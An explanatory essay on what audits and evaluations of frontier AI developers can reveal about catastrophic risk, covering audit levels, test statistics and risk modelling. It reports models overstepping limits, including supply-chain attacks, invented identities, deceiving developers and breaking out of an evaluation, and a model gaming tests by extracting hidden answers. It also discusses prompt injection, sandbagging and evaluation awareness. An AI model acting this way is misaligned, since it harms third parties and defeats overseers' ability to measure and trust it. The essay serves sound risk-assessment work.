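# What audits of frontier AI developers can and cannot observe about catastrophic risk

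## What an audit examines and what a catastrophe would require

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an audit, an outside party examines a developer's systems and practices and compares what it finds with a standard or with the developer's own claims. Auditors use non-public information, which journalists and academics trying out the public product do not have. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. Auditors run evaluations and check the ones that developers have run, but they also read internal documents, interview staff and trace how particular decisions were made.

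Much of an audit concerns the developer's safety framework, the published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Adherence is how far the developer does what the framework commits it to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' industry body, describes the usual sequence. The company first tests whether a new model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests those, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

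California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The act applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations,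 and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

Tail risk is the probability of very large, very rare losses. A bad hurricane costs insurers many times California's $1 billion threshold, so the threshold marks roughly where the tail of AI losses begins and does not specify how large those losses could be.

### Four claims about one rule

Someone who reports that a developer passed its audit could mean any of four things:

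1. The document exists: the developer has written and published a safety framework.
2. The process is followed: staff do what the framework commits them to.
3. The safeguard works: it stops what it should stop.
4. Catastrophic loss is improbable.

A rule against the theft of model weights illustrates the gap between what an audit examines and what a catastrophe would require. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. A developer's framework could, for example, forbid anyone to copy weights off the company's servers unless two named officers approve.

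Opening the company's website is enough, or nearly enough, to establish that the document exists. The act lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. An outside reader may therefore learn that there is a rule about weights without learning what it is, while an auditor can ask for the unredacted version. The act requires the developer to describe its approach but sets no minimum strength for it, so a weak rule would satisfy the duty to publish if it were plainly described.

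To check whether staff follow the rule, the auditor collects transfer logs and approval tickets, interviews the engineers who handle weights, and traces a sample of transfers from request to completion. If 200 sampled transfers each have both approvals, that is good evidence about those 200 transfers, but a copy that bypassed the logging system would not appear in the sample. Even perfect compliance may not protect the weights, because the two officers may approve every request, or the rule may cover the main servers but not a backup stored elsewhere.

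To learn whether the safeguard works, somebody has to try to steal the weights. Companies in other industries hire penetration testers to attack their systems for this purpose, but the results depend on who is attacking. If a contracted team fails in a month, it has shown only that it could not steal the weights in that time. An intelligence service with years to try and money for bribes might succeed. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider checks whether the developer's own assessment was sound, from robustness testing, in which the outsider challenges the conclusion with methods of its own choosing. An auditor could do confirmation very well and still not know whether the safeguard would prevent a theft.

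Even if nobody could ever steal the weights, catastrophic loss could still be likely, because customers could misuse the model through the ordinary product, or the model could do damage while working for the developer. Loss could also be unlikely despite poor security if the model cannot do much harm in anyone's hands. An estimate of the probability of loss has to account for how many groups would try to steal a model, how skilled they are, what they could do with it, and how well their victims could defend themselves. Neither the company's transfer logs nor the penetration testers' report contains any of this information.

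A good outcome also doesn't establish the other items on the list. A company that has never had its model weights stolen may have staff who ignore its security rules and defenses that no capable attacker has tested.

The laws and agreements that now call for audits mostly concern whether staff follow the process. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the first American state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, starting January 1, 2028. California regulates who may audit but does not require anyone to commission an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state's statutes define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The White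 House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, comes closer to covering whether safeguards work, since it calls for an external auditor to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. However, it is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test. There is also no settled view of what an adequate audit should include. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts to advise in November on whether California should set standards for this and whether evaluators should be embedded in the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

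### The conditions for a catastrophe

A loss on the scale that SB 53 describes requires four things: a model with a dangerous capability, something that turns the capability to harm, a failed safeguard, and people or systems that the resulting act can hurt on a large scale. The second can be a malicious user or a harmful tendency in the model itself. For example, a model could supply the expertise that someone lacks to make a biological weapon, the filters could fail to stop the conversation, and that person could then find materials and a laboratory at a time when no vaccine is in stock. A model could escape its developer's control without a malicious user if it had a tendency to do so and the safeguards meant to contain it failed.

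The capability needed for a catastrophe lies largely inside the company, in the model's weights, where evaluators can probe for it. But customers also connect models to tools and other software, and the combination may be able to do things that the model alone cannot. A harmful tendency also lies inside the model, but it is harder to find, because an auditor who sees only behaviour has to assume that the model will behave similarly after the test. Most safeguards are the company's own: training models to refuse requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and securing the weights. Others belong to outside parties, such as laboratory suppliers that vet their customers.

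A malicious user is outside the company, and the developer sees only an account and a series of requests. These provide some evidence of intent, but if the model is stolen, the developer sees nothing the thief does with it. An audit of the developer cannot observe exposure at all. For example, no amount of access to an AI company will reveal whether hospitals have patched their software.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, concedes that whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable depends partly on where the model will be used and on the broader risk landscape. Under SB 53, whether a model's answer counts towards catastrophic risk also depends partly on what is already in libraries and on websites, because the law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

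A little arithmetic makes the gap concrete. Take one path to catastrophe and let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *f* the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, and *h* the share of those that end in a loss above the threshold. The expected number of catastrophes per year along that path is then

*a* × *f* × *h*,

and the total is the sum over all paths. Suppose that excellent testing has put *f* at one in a thousand. With ten attempts a year, of which one in ten successes would end in catastrophe, the expected rate is 10 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one catastrophe in a thousand years. With a thousand attempts a year and even odds of catastrophe after each success it is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5, or one every two years. (The numbers are invented.) The safeguard is identical in both worlds, and an auditor inside the company would write the same report in each. Real attackers also differ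 in skill, so that a single value of *f* is itself a simplification, and probably a flattering one where the most skilled attackers are also the ones who could do most with a success.

An examination of the company alone can support a low estimate of risk in one important way, by showing that the model lacks the capability that a path to catastrophe requires. That path then contributes nothing to the risk, however many people want to cause harm and however vulnerable the world is. For this reason, developers test capabilities first, and a model that stays below the threshold does not trigger further safeguards. But the argument requires a test that draws out everything the model can do, and it covers only the path and model version tested.

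### Four levels of assurance

What an auditor can examine also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Gray-box access lies between the two and might include the model's written reasoning.

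In January 2026, Miles Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the most developed scale for the depth of a whole audit. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that argues for independent audits of the leading laboratories (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Each AAL gives auditors the access of the level below and adds more.

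| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some filters switched on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some adversarial testing; interviews with key staff |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and decision records | Re-running some of the developer's own evaluations; longer attacks on safeguards; checking that the audited model is the one in use |
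| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as the company takes them |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; site inspections at short notice | Verification of the computer hardware; several independent audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers |

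An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. The audit can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps in the paperwork, but it cannot tell whether practice matches the documents or protect against deliberate concealment. For the rule about weights, it can confirm little more than that the rule exists. An AAL-2 audit also examines practice, and can expose negligence or a developer's habit of reporting only its favourable results within the areas the auditor sampled. It assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but Brundage and his co-authors accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that takes every opportunity to cheat, and even it does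 not cover evasion techniques that nobody has yet imagined or undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

The top two levels of this scale, AAL-3 and AAL-4, did not exist in practice when it was published. The paper proposing the scale described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, and guessed that they could become feasible in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. In the meantime, it called for every frontier system to get at least an AAL-1 audit and for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Evaluators now sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, as a California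 legislator behind the state's auditor laws complained to Jefferson Public Radio.

The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whatever it is about, not how close that conclusion comes to showing that catastrophic loss is improbable. An AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a company had followed a worthless rule. The scale comes with an example conclusion for each level: at AAL-1, the auditor found no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks; at AAL-2, the company followed its release procedure; at AAL-3, there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size; and at AAL-4, the company complied with restrictions on further training. None of these gives a probability of loss. Brundage and his co-authors do intend the higher levels to yield better estimates of the risk a company poses as a whole, partly by avoiding what they call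 abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges the whole by one well-behaved part. But an AAL-4 audit shows no more about the attackers or the exposed hospitals than an AAL-1 audit does.

### What an insurer would rely on

An insurer cannot see how carefully a developer works, and it has reason to fear that the most careless companies will be the most eager to buy cover. Requiring a passed audit would screen some of them out and give the rest a reason to maintain their safeguards after signing. A public reinsurer, meaning a state that covers losses too large for private insurers, has a further reason to require audits, since taxpayers would otherwise be backing companies that nobody had checked. A pass can already save a company money in California, where, Mondaq reports, an audit can help reduce legal liability for AI harms. For frequent, modest losses, the arrangement could work even with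 mediocre audits, because the insurer would correct its prices as claims came in. Brundage and his co-authors think insurance suits the operational risks of deployed systems better than the deeply uncertain risks of frontier development. The public reinsurer is in the worst position because it pays only for extreme losses, and there may be no claims for decades before a ruinous one. It would be relying on the claim that catastrophic loss is improbable, when the audit might show only that staff followed the process and there would be no loss history to test the claim against.

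## Statistical theory: how much a clean test record says about rare failures

An insurer with no loss history to price from has to rely on tests, and a test for a dangerous failure usually ends without one. Statisticians can calculate fairly exactly how much evidence such a result provides.

Suppose a model fails on each run with some unknown probability *q*. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. The larger *q* is, the luckier such a streak would have to be, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which the chance of the streak drops to 5%:

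(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3, and for small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*. So *q* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a service that handles a million comparable runs a day, that would mean up to 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but nobody could tell from the test record. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs.

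For short questions and answers, three million runs is expensive but possible. Tests of AI agents, which work through a long task on their own, are another matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted way in, and set OpenAI's models to break into it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $1.7 million, nearly three times the top of Brundage's estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. AISI did 12, and the model broke in every time, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. If it had instead failed all 12 times, its true success rate could still have been 22%. (For samples this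 small, 3/*n* is slightly too high.)

### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the test resembles real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

Runs of one model share the same weights and often nearly the same prompt, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If an evaluator runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 10,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, not 0.03%. Failures also cluster. AISI reviewed 122 runs of its own cyber tests from the summer of 2026 and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. An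 evaluator estimating a failure rate from these runs could count 19 failures, 10, or a handful, and each count would give a different confidence interval.

Tests can overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, OpenAI says it built one set of benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Error rates on those benchmarks therefore overstate how often the model fails in ordinary traffic. Tests can also understate the risk from attackers, who drop the prompts that fail and refine the ones that nearly work, so their prompts are not a random sample. Attackers can also repeat their attempts. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from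 96.23%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would still need only about 330 tries for even odds of getting through. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also make it behave better during the test than afterwards. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

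A clean test record is evidence only about the system that was tested. Flight software stays the same until somebody changes it and certifies it again, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion. The conditions favoured the attacker, because according to Help Net Security the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, no number of failed break-ins by Sol would have been evidence about Astra. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. AISI has also found that raising the cap on the computing power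 an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a customer who allows more computing power than the evaluator did is in effect using a stronger system than the one that passed.

### Results on ultra-reliable systems

Engineers faced the sample-size problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, which usually had to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to demonstrate the stricter figure. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take, on average, about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114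 years, and one failure is a very poor basis for estimating a rate.

Engineers fix the bugs they find in testing, which lowers the failure rate. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether that trend could substitute for the missing years of testing. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Projecting the trend forward, they found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug turns up more rarely than the one before. Developers who patch jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training to refuse) as their testers discover them may well be on a similar curve, so large gains from early patches are not a reason to think they are close to finding the last dangerous jailbreak.

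Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that requirements for critical software are often at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They said this is more often because nobody can demonstrate that a system meets the requirements than because nobody can build one that does. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that a demand for fewer than one failure per billion hours in some safety-critical systems had prompted the earlier paper.

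A clean test record builds confidence slowly. Someone who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, and then watches a system run for *T* hours without failing, should put the chance of another *t* clean hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After a clean year, the chance of another clean year is one half, and the chance of a clean century is about 1%. People can reasonably be more confident if they have other grounds, such as knowledge of how the system works inside, but the extra confidence then depends on those grounds, which somebody should examine. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

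Self-driving cars brought the same arithmetic back. American drivers cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take nearly 14 years. That is the easy version. Showing that the cars are somewhat *better* than people means telling two similar rates apart, which requires waiting for many crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), put the total at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety as far as deaths and injuries are concerned. (Anyone hoping to show that developers who keep to their safety frameworks have fewer disasters than developers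 who don't would face the same problem with far fewer developers than there are cars.)

People who test AI models have some advantages over people who test aircraft. Copies of a model cost little to make, and a test can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli showed that a system that receives only one input a month, but that testers can try ten times a second, could meet the billion-to-one standard after 16 days. Testers can therefore collect very large clean samples for a narrow behaviour that a computer can grade automatically. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that somebody must decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. Nobody can check three million times whether a set of laboratory instructions would yield a pathogen. No run is a trial of the catastrophe itself, either. At most, the runs help to estimate what share of attempts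 would get past the safeguards.

### A pass as the result of a diagnostic test

An audit is more than a pile of test runs. Its outcome is a judgement, and one can treat that judgement the way a doctor treats a screening test. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a hazardous condition is present, such as a safeguard that a competent attacker could defeat. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of cases with a hazard that the audit fails, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a hazard that it fails anyway. (Here *f* no longer stands for the share of attempts that get past a safeguard.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the hazard is present after a pass is

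*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose auditors test 1,000 developers, of whom 50 (5%) have the hazard and 950 do not. If the auditors wrongly fail 10% of the 950, the other 855 pass. The probability that a developer who passes has the hazard then depends on how many of the 50 also pass.

| Detection rate | Developers with the hazard who pass | Developers without it who pass | Probability of the hazard after a pass |
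|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 855 | about 0.6% |
| 40% | 30 | 855 | about 3.4% |
| 10% | 45 | 855 | 5% |

In the bottom row, a pass gives no information about the hazard. When *s* equals *f*, the terms (1 − *s*) and (1 − *f*) cancel and the formula returns *p*. An auditor who failed one developer in ten by drawing lots would provide as much information. If an audit penalises candour, for instance by failing companies that keep frank records of their problems and passing those with tidy paperwork, *s* could fall below *f*. The hazard would then be more likely after a pass than before it. With *s* at 5% and *f* at 20%, its probability rises from 5% to 5.9%.

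The starting probability matters as much as the audit, and nobody knows it. If half of developers had the hazard, an audit with a 40% detection rate would leave the probability at 40% after a pass. Even with 90% detection, only 45 of the 140 developers who fail in the example have the hazard, so a public reinsurer that refused cover to everyone who failed would mostly turn away companies without it. That policy might be justified, but companies would fight it.

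Suppose the reinsurer wants the probability of the hazard after a pass to be one in 10,000. With the same 5% starting point and 10% false alarms, the detection rate would have to be about 99.8%. To verify that rate by experiment, researchers would have to plant known faults and see whether the auditor finds them. By the rule of three, demonstrating a miss rate below 0.17% takes roughly 1,750 planted faults, all of them caught, so extreme confidence in an audit needs as much testing as extreme confidence in the system.

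Several audits can give stronger evidence than one if their mistakes are unrelated. Six independent passes from auditors with a 40% detection rate would lower the probability of a hidden problem a little further than one pass from an auditor with a 90% rate. But auditors who use the same tests, see the same documents and interview the same staff will probably miss the same things, in which case the later passes add almost nothing to the first. Engineers made a similar assumption about software. They hoped to make it ultra-reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which they assumed would fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that no feasible experiment could justify that assumption at the reliability levels that mattered.

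### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Counting failures discards information about how close a model came to failing. A model that refused a thousand dangerous requests has a count of zero whether or not it was close to complying with some of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, estimates an elicitation probability for each query, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that look safe have a small chance of producing the behaviour, and these chances add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is 63%.

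Jones and colleagues then concentrated on the worst queries. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from shorter records, suggests that the top end of a distribution follows a regular pattern. In the version they adopted, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability by the same proportion. In an invented example, the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent, in powers of ten, has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and a further third gives about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest scores. An evaluator might therefore see only refusals from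 the original thousand queries and still have good reason to expect the behaviour in wider use.

This method has at least been properly tested. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries, forecast the worst cases from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the remaining queries. When they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were that close. The average error there was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must often have been far off, though mostly for probabilities that were tiny anyway. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the data. Forecasts that are too low are the more worrying error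 for an insurer, because they make the risk look smaller than it is.

None of the experiments extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues argue that going further only means extending the same line. They may be right, but nobody has checked. They also drew test queries and "deployment" queries from the same source, and their simulated adversaries did not adapt to the model's answers. The extrapolation also assumes that the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. If a model misbehaved only in response to a trigger that the test never included, its elicitation probabilities in the test would be near zero, with no trend to extrapolate.

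Most of the forecasts used the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words, which an auditor with black-box access may not get. Without them, the auditor has to sample each query many times. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per query, and sometimes 500, in their more realistic experiment. If an auditor can do this, the method gives better evidence that a safeguard works against a named behaviour than a raw count does, as long as the users stay roughly the same.

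### Precursors

Aviation investigators study near misses because they are much more common than crashes. A near miss is an example of a precursor, a smaller and more frequent event that shares part of its causal path with a catastrophe. The rate of catastrophe along that path is the precursor rate multiplied by the share of precursors that lead to catastrophe. Testers can often measure the precursor rate with a few dozen runs.

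In September 2026, AISI published a measurement of this kind. It gave OpenAI's models a security test inside a simulated internet and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips malicious code into software that other people then install, on software outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. During the runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even where it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after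 AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope.

A rate of 29.2% is easy to measure, and the difference from Sol's rate is large enough to take seriously. The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence. The two nonzero percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks and 3 attacks. If AISI ran that many, GPT-5.5 could have a true rate of 6%, about the same as Sol's, and still show no attacks.

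AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the figure describes the model's tendency without them. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from this figure, one would also need to know how often the safeguards would stop the attack, how often real developers would fall for it, and how often the malicious code would then do damage on the scale that SB 53 describes. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real.

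Results also depend heavily on the choice of scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used that incident to build a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is hard or impossible. Sol, without safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. An insurer would therefore charge more for Astra if it set premiums by AISI's test, but more for Sol if it used OpenAI's. Both results may be correct, because training that removes one form of overstepping does not necessarily remove another, and OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident when it was preparing Astra for release.

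There is a little evidence that this precursor is more than an artefact of the simulation. Mythos 5, which is not the model AISI later tested, attempted a supply-chain attack on real targets during AISI's own testing in July 2026. But nobody has shown that models with a higher rate of such attacks in simulation also have a higher rate in use, or worked out what fraction of the attacks would end in a very large loss. In aviation, that fraction comes from a long record of crashes and near misses, but AI has no record of equivalent disasters.

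### Scenario models and expert judgement

When there is too little data to estimate a risk, analysts ask experts. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s. They list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, applied the idea to AI in late 2025 with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps. Experts, and language models standing in for them, then estimate how an AI system with a given score on standard hacking tests would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. A simulation combines the estimates into a range.

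Of these methods, only this one directly addresses the claim that catastrophic loss is improbable. It includes the attackers and victims as well as the developer, and it shows where audit evidence would enter the calculation. For example, an underwriter could ask how much the expected loss would fall if an audit halved the safeguard's failure rate. If the loss would hardly fall because most of the risk comes from stolen models, the audit covers the wrong safeguard.

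The weakness is in the inputs, which are expert estimates. If a path has five steps and each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, unrelated errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 12. But experts in a small field read the same papers and hear the same rumours. If they err in the same direction on every step, the product is off by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A simulated rate of one catastrophe in a thousand years could then be consistent with a true rate of one every four years. The width of the simulated range depends on whether the modeller assumes that errors are unrelated or shared, and the modeller cannot tell which is right from the experts' answers alone.

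Analysts can check parts of such a model. They can ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, and they can compare some inputs, such as the number of ransomware attacks each year, with records. The link between test scores and real attacks is much harder to check, and it goes out of date. An expert who had watched GPT-5.6 Sol fail every attempt at Zero Energy would have had little reason to predict that the next AI model would never fail. Analysts have no record against which to check the final output, the annual probability of a catastrophe. A model of this kind can therefore organise what people believe about the risk and reveal disagreement about a particular step, but a reinsurer would be wrong to treat its output as a measured frequency.

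The sum also leaves out any path that no one thought of. AISI built its supply-chain scenario with knowledge of earlier incidents, and it says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

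## Arguments about failure modes nobody has listed

More tests of the usual kind may not reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but not what it can't, and that they cannot robustly assess the risk from a model acting on its own. Both were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. If they are right, an auditor cannot make the best argument that evidence from inside a company could support, which is that the model lacks the capability a catastrophe requires.

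### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Their argument has six steps:

1. A model that completes a task has the ability to complete it. Success therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have drawn the ability out. Nobody has a principled way to tell which.
3. Failure therefore sets no upper bound, because better prompts, better tools or further training might turn it into success.
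4. For misuse by people, evaluators may not need an upper bound. They only have to get more out of the model than attackers could.
5. For a model acting on its own, they do need one. The model may use abilities that no evaluator found, and it may deliberately do badly on a test.
6. What a model does with its abilities also depends on its tendencies, and good behaviour in tests cannot establish how it would behave in new situations.

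Their main evidence that a model's failure on a test can be misleading comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

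A model's failures on tests are still informative, even though a first team of evaluators can be badly wrong about what it can do. A model that fails two-hour tasks for ten different teams, each with its own tools, probably cannot run a year-long project. Barnett and Thiergart also make the more cautious claim that a failure is not strong evidence on its own, which is easier to defend than a flat denial that evaluations can set upper bounds. Evaluators could estimate the usual size of the error by retesting old models with new tools and recording how far the scores rise. That would give a probable upper bound, though only for the methods invented by then.

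### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR obtained three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored the cheating.

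| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Even the lower bound is doubtful, because a model that extracts the answer has not shown that it can write the program. An auditor worried about break-ins might find the ability to extract answers more alarming than the ability to write the program. To establish what Sol could do, somebody had to look at how it succeeded and decide which successes counted.

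The upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This inference was sensible, but it assumes that Sol was not a sharp break from earlier models. An auditor would most need the test to work if there were such a break.

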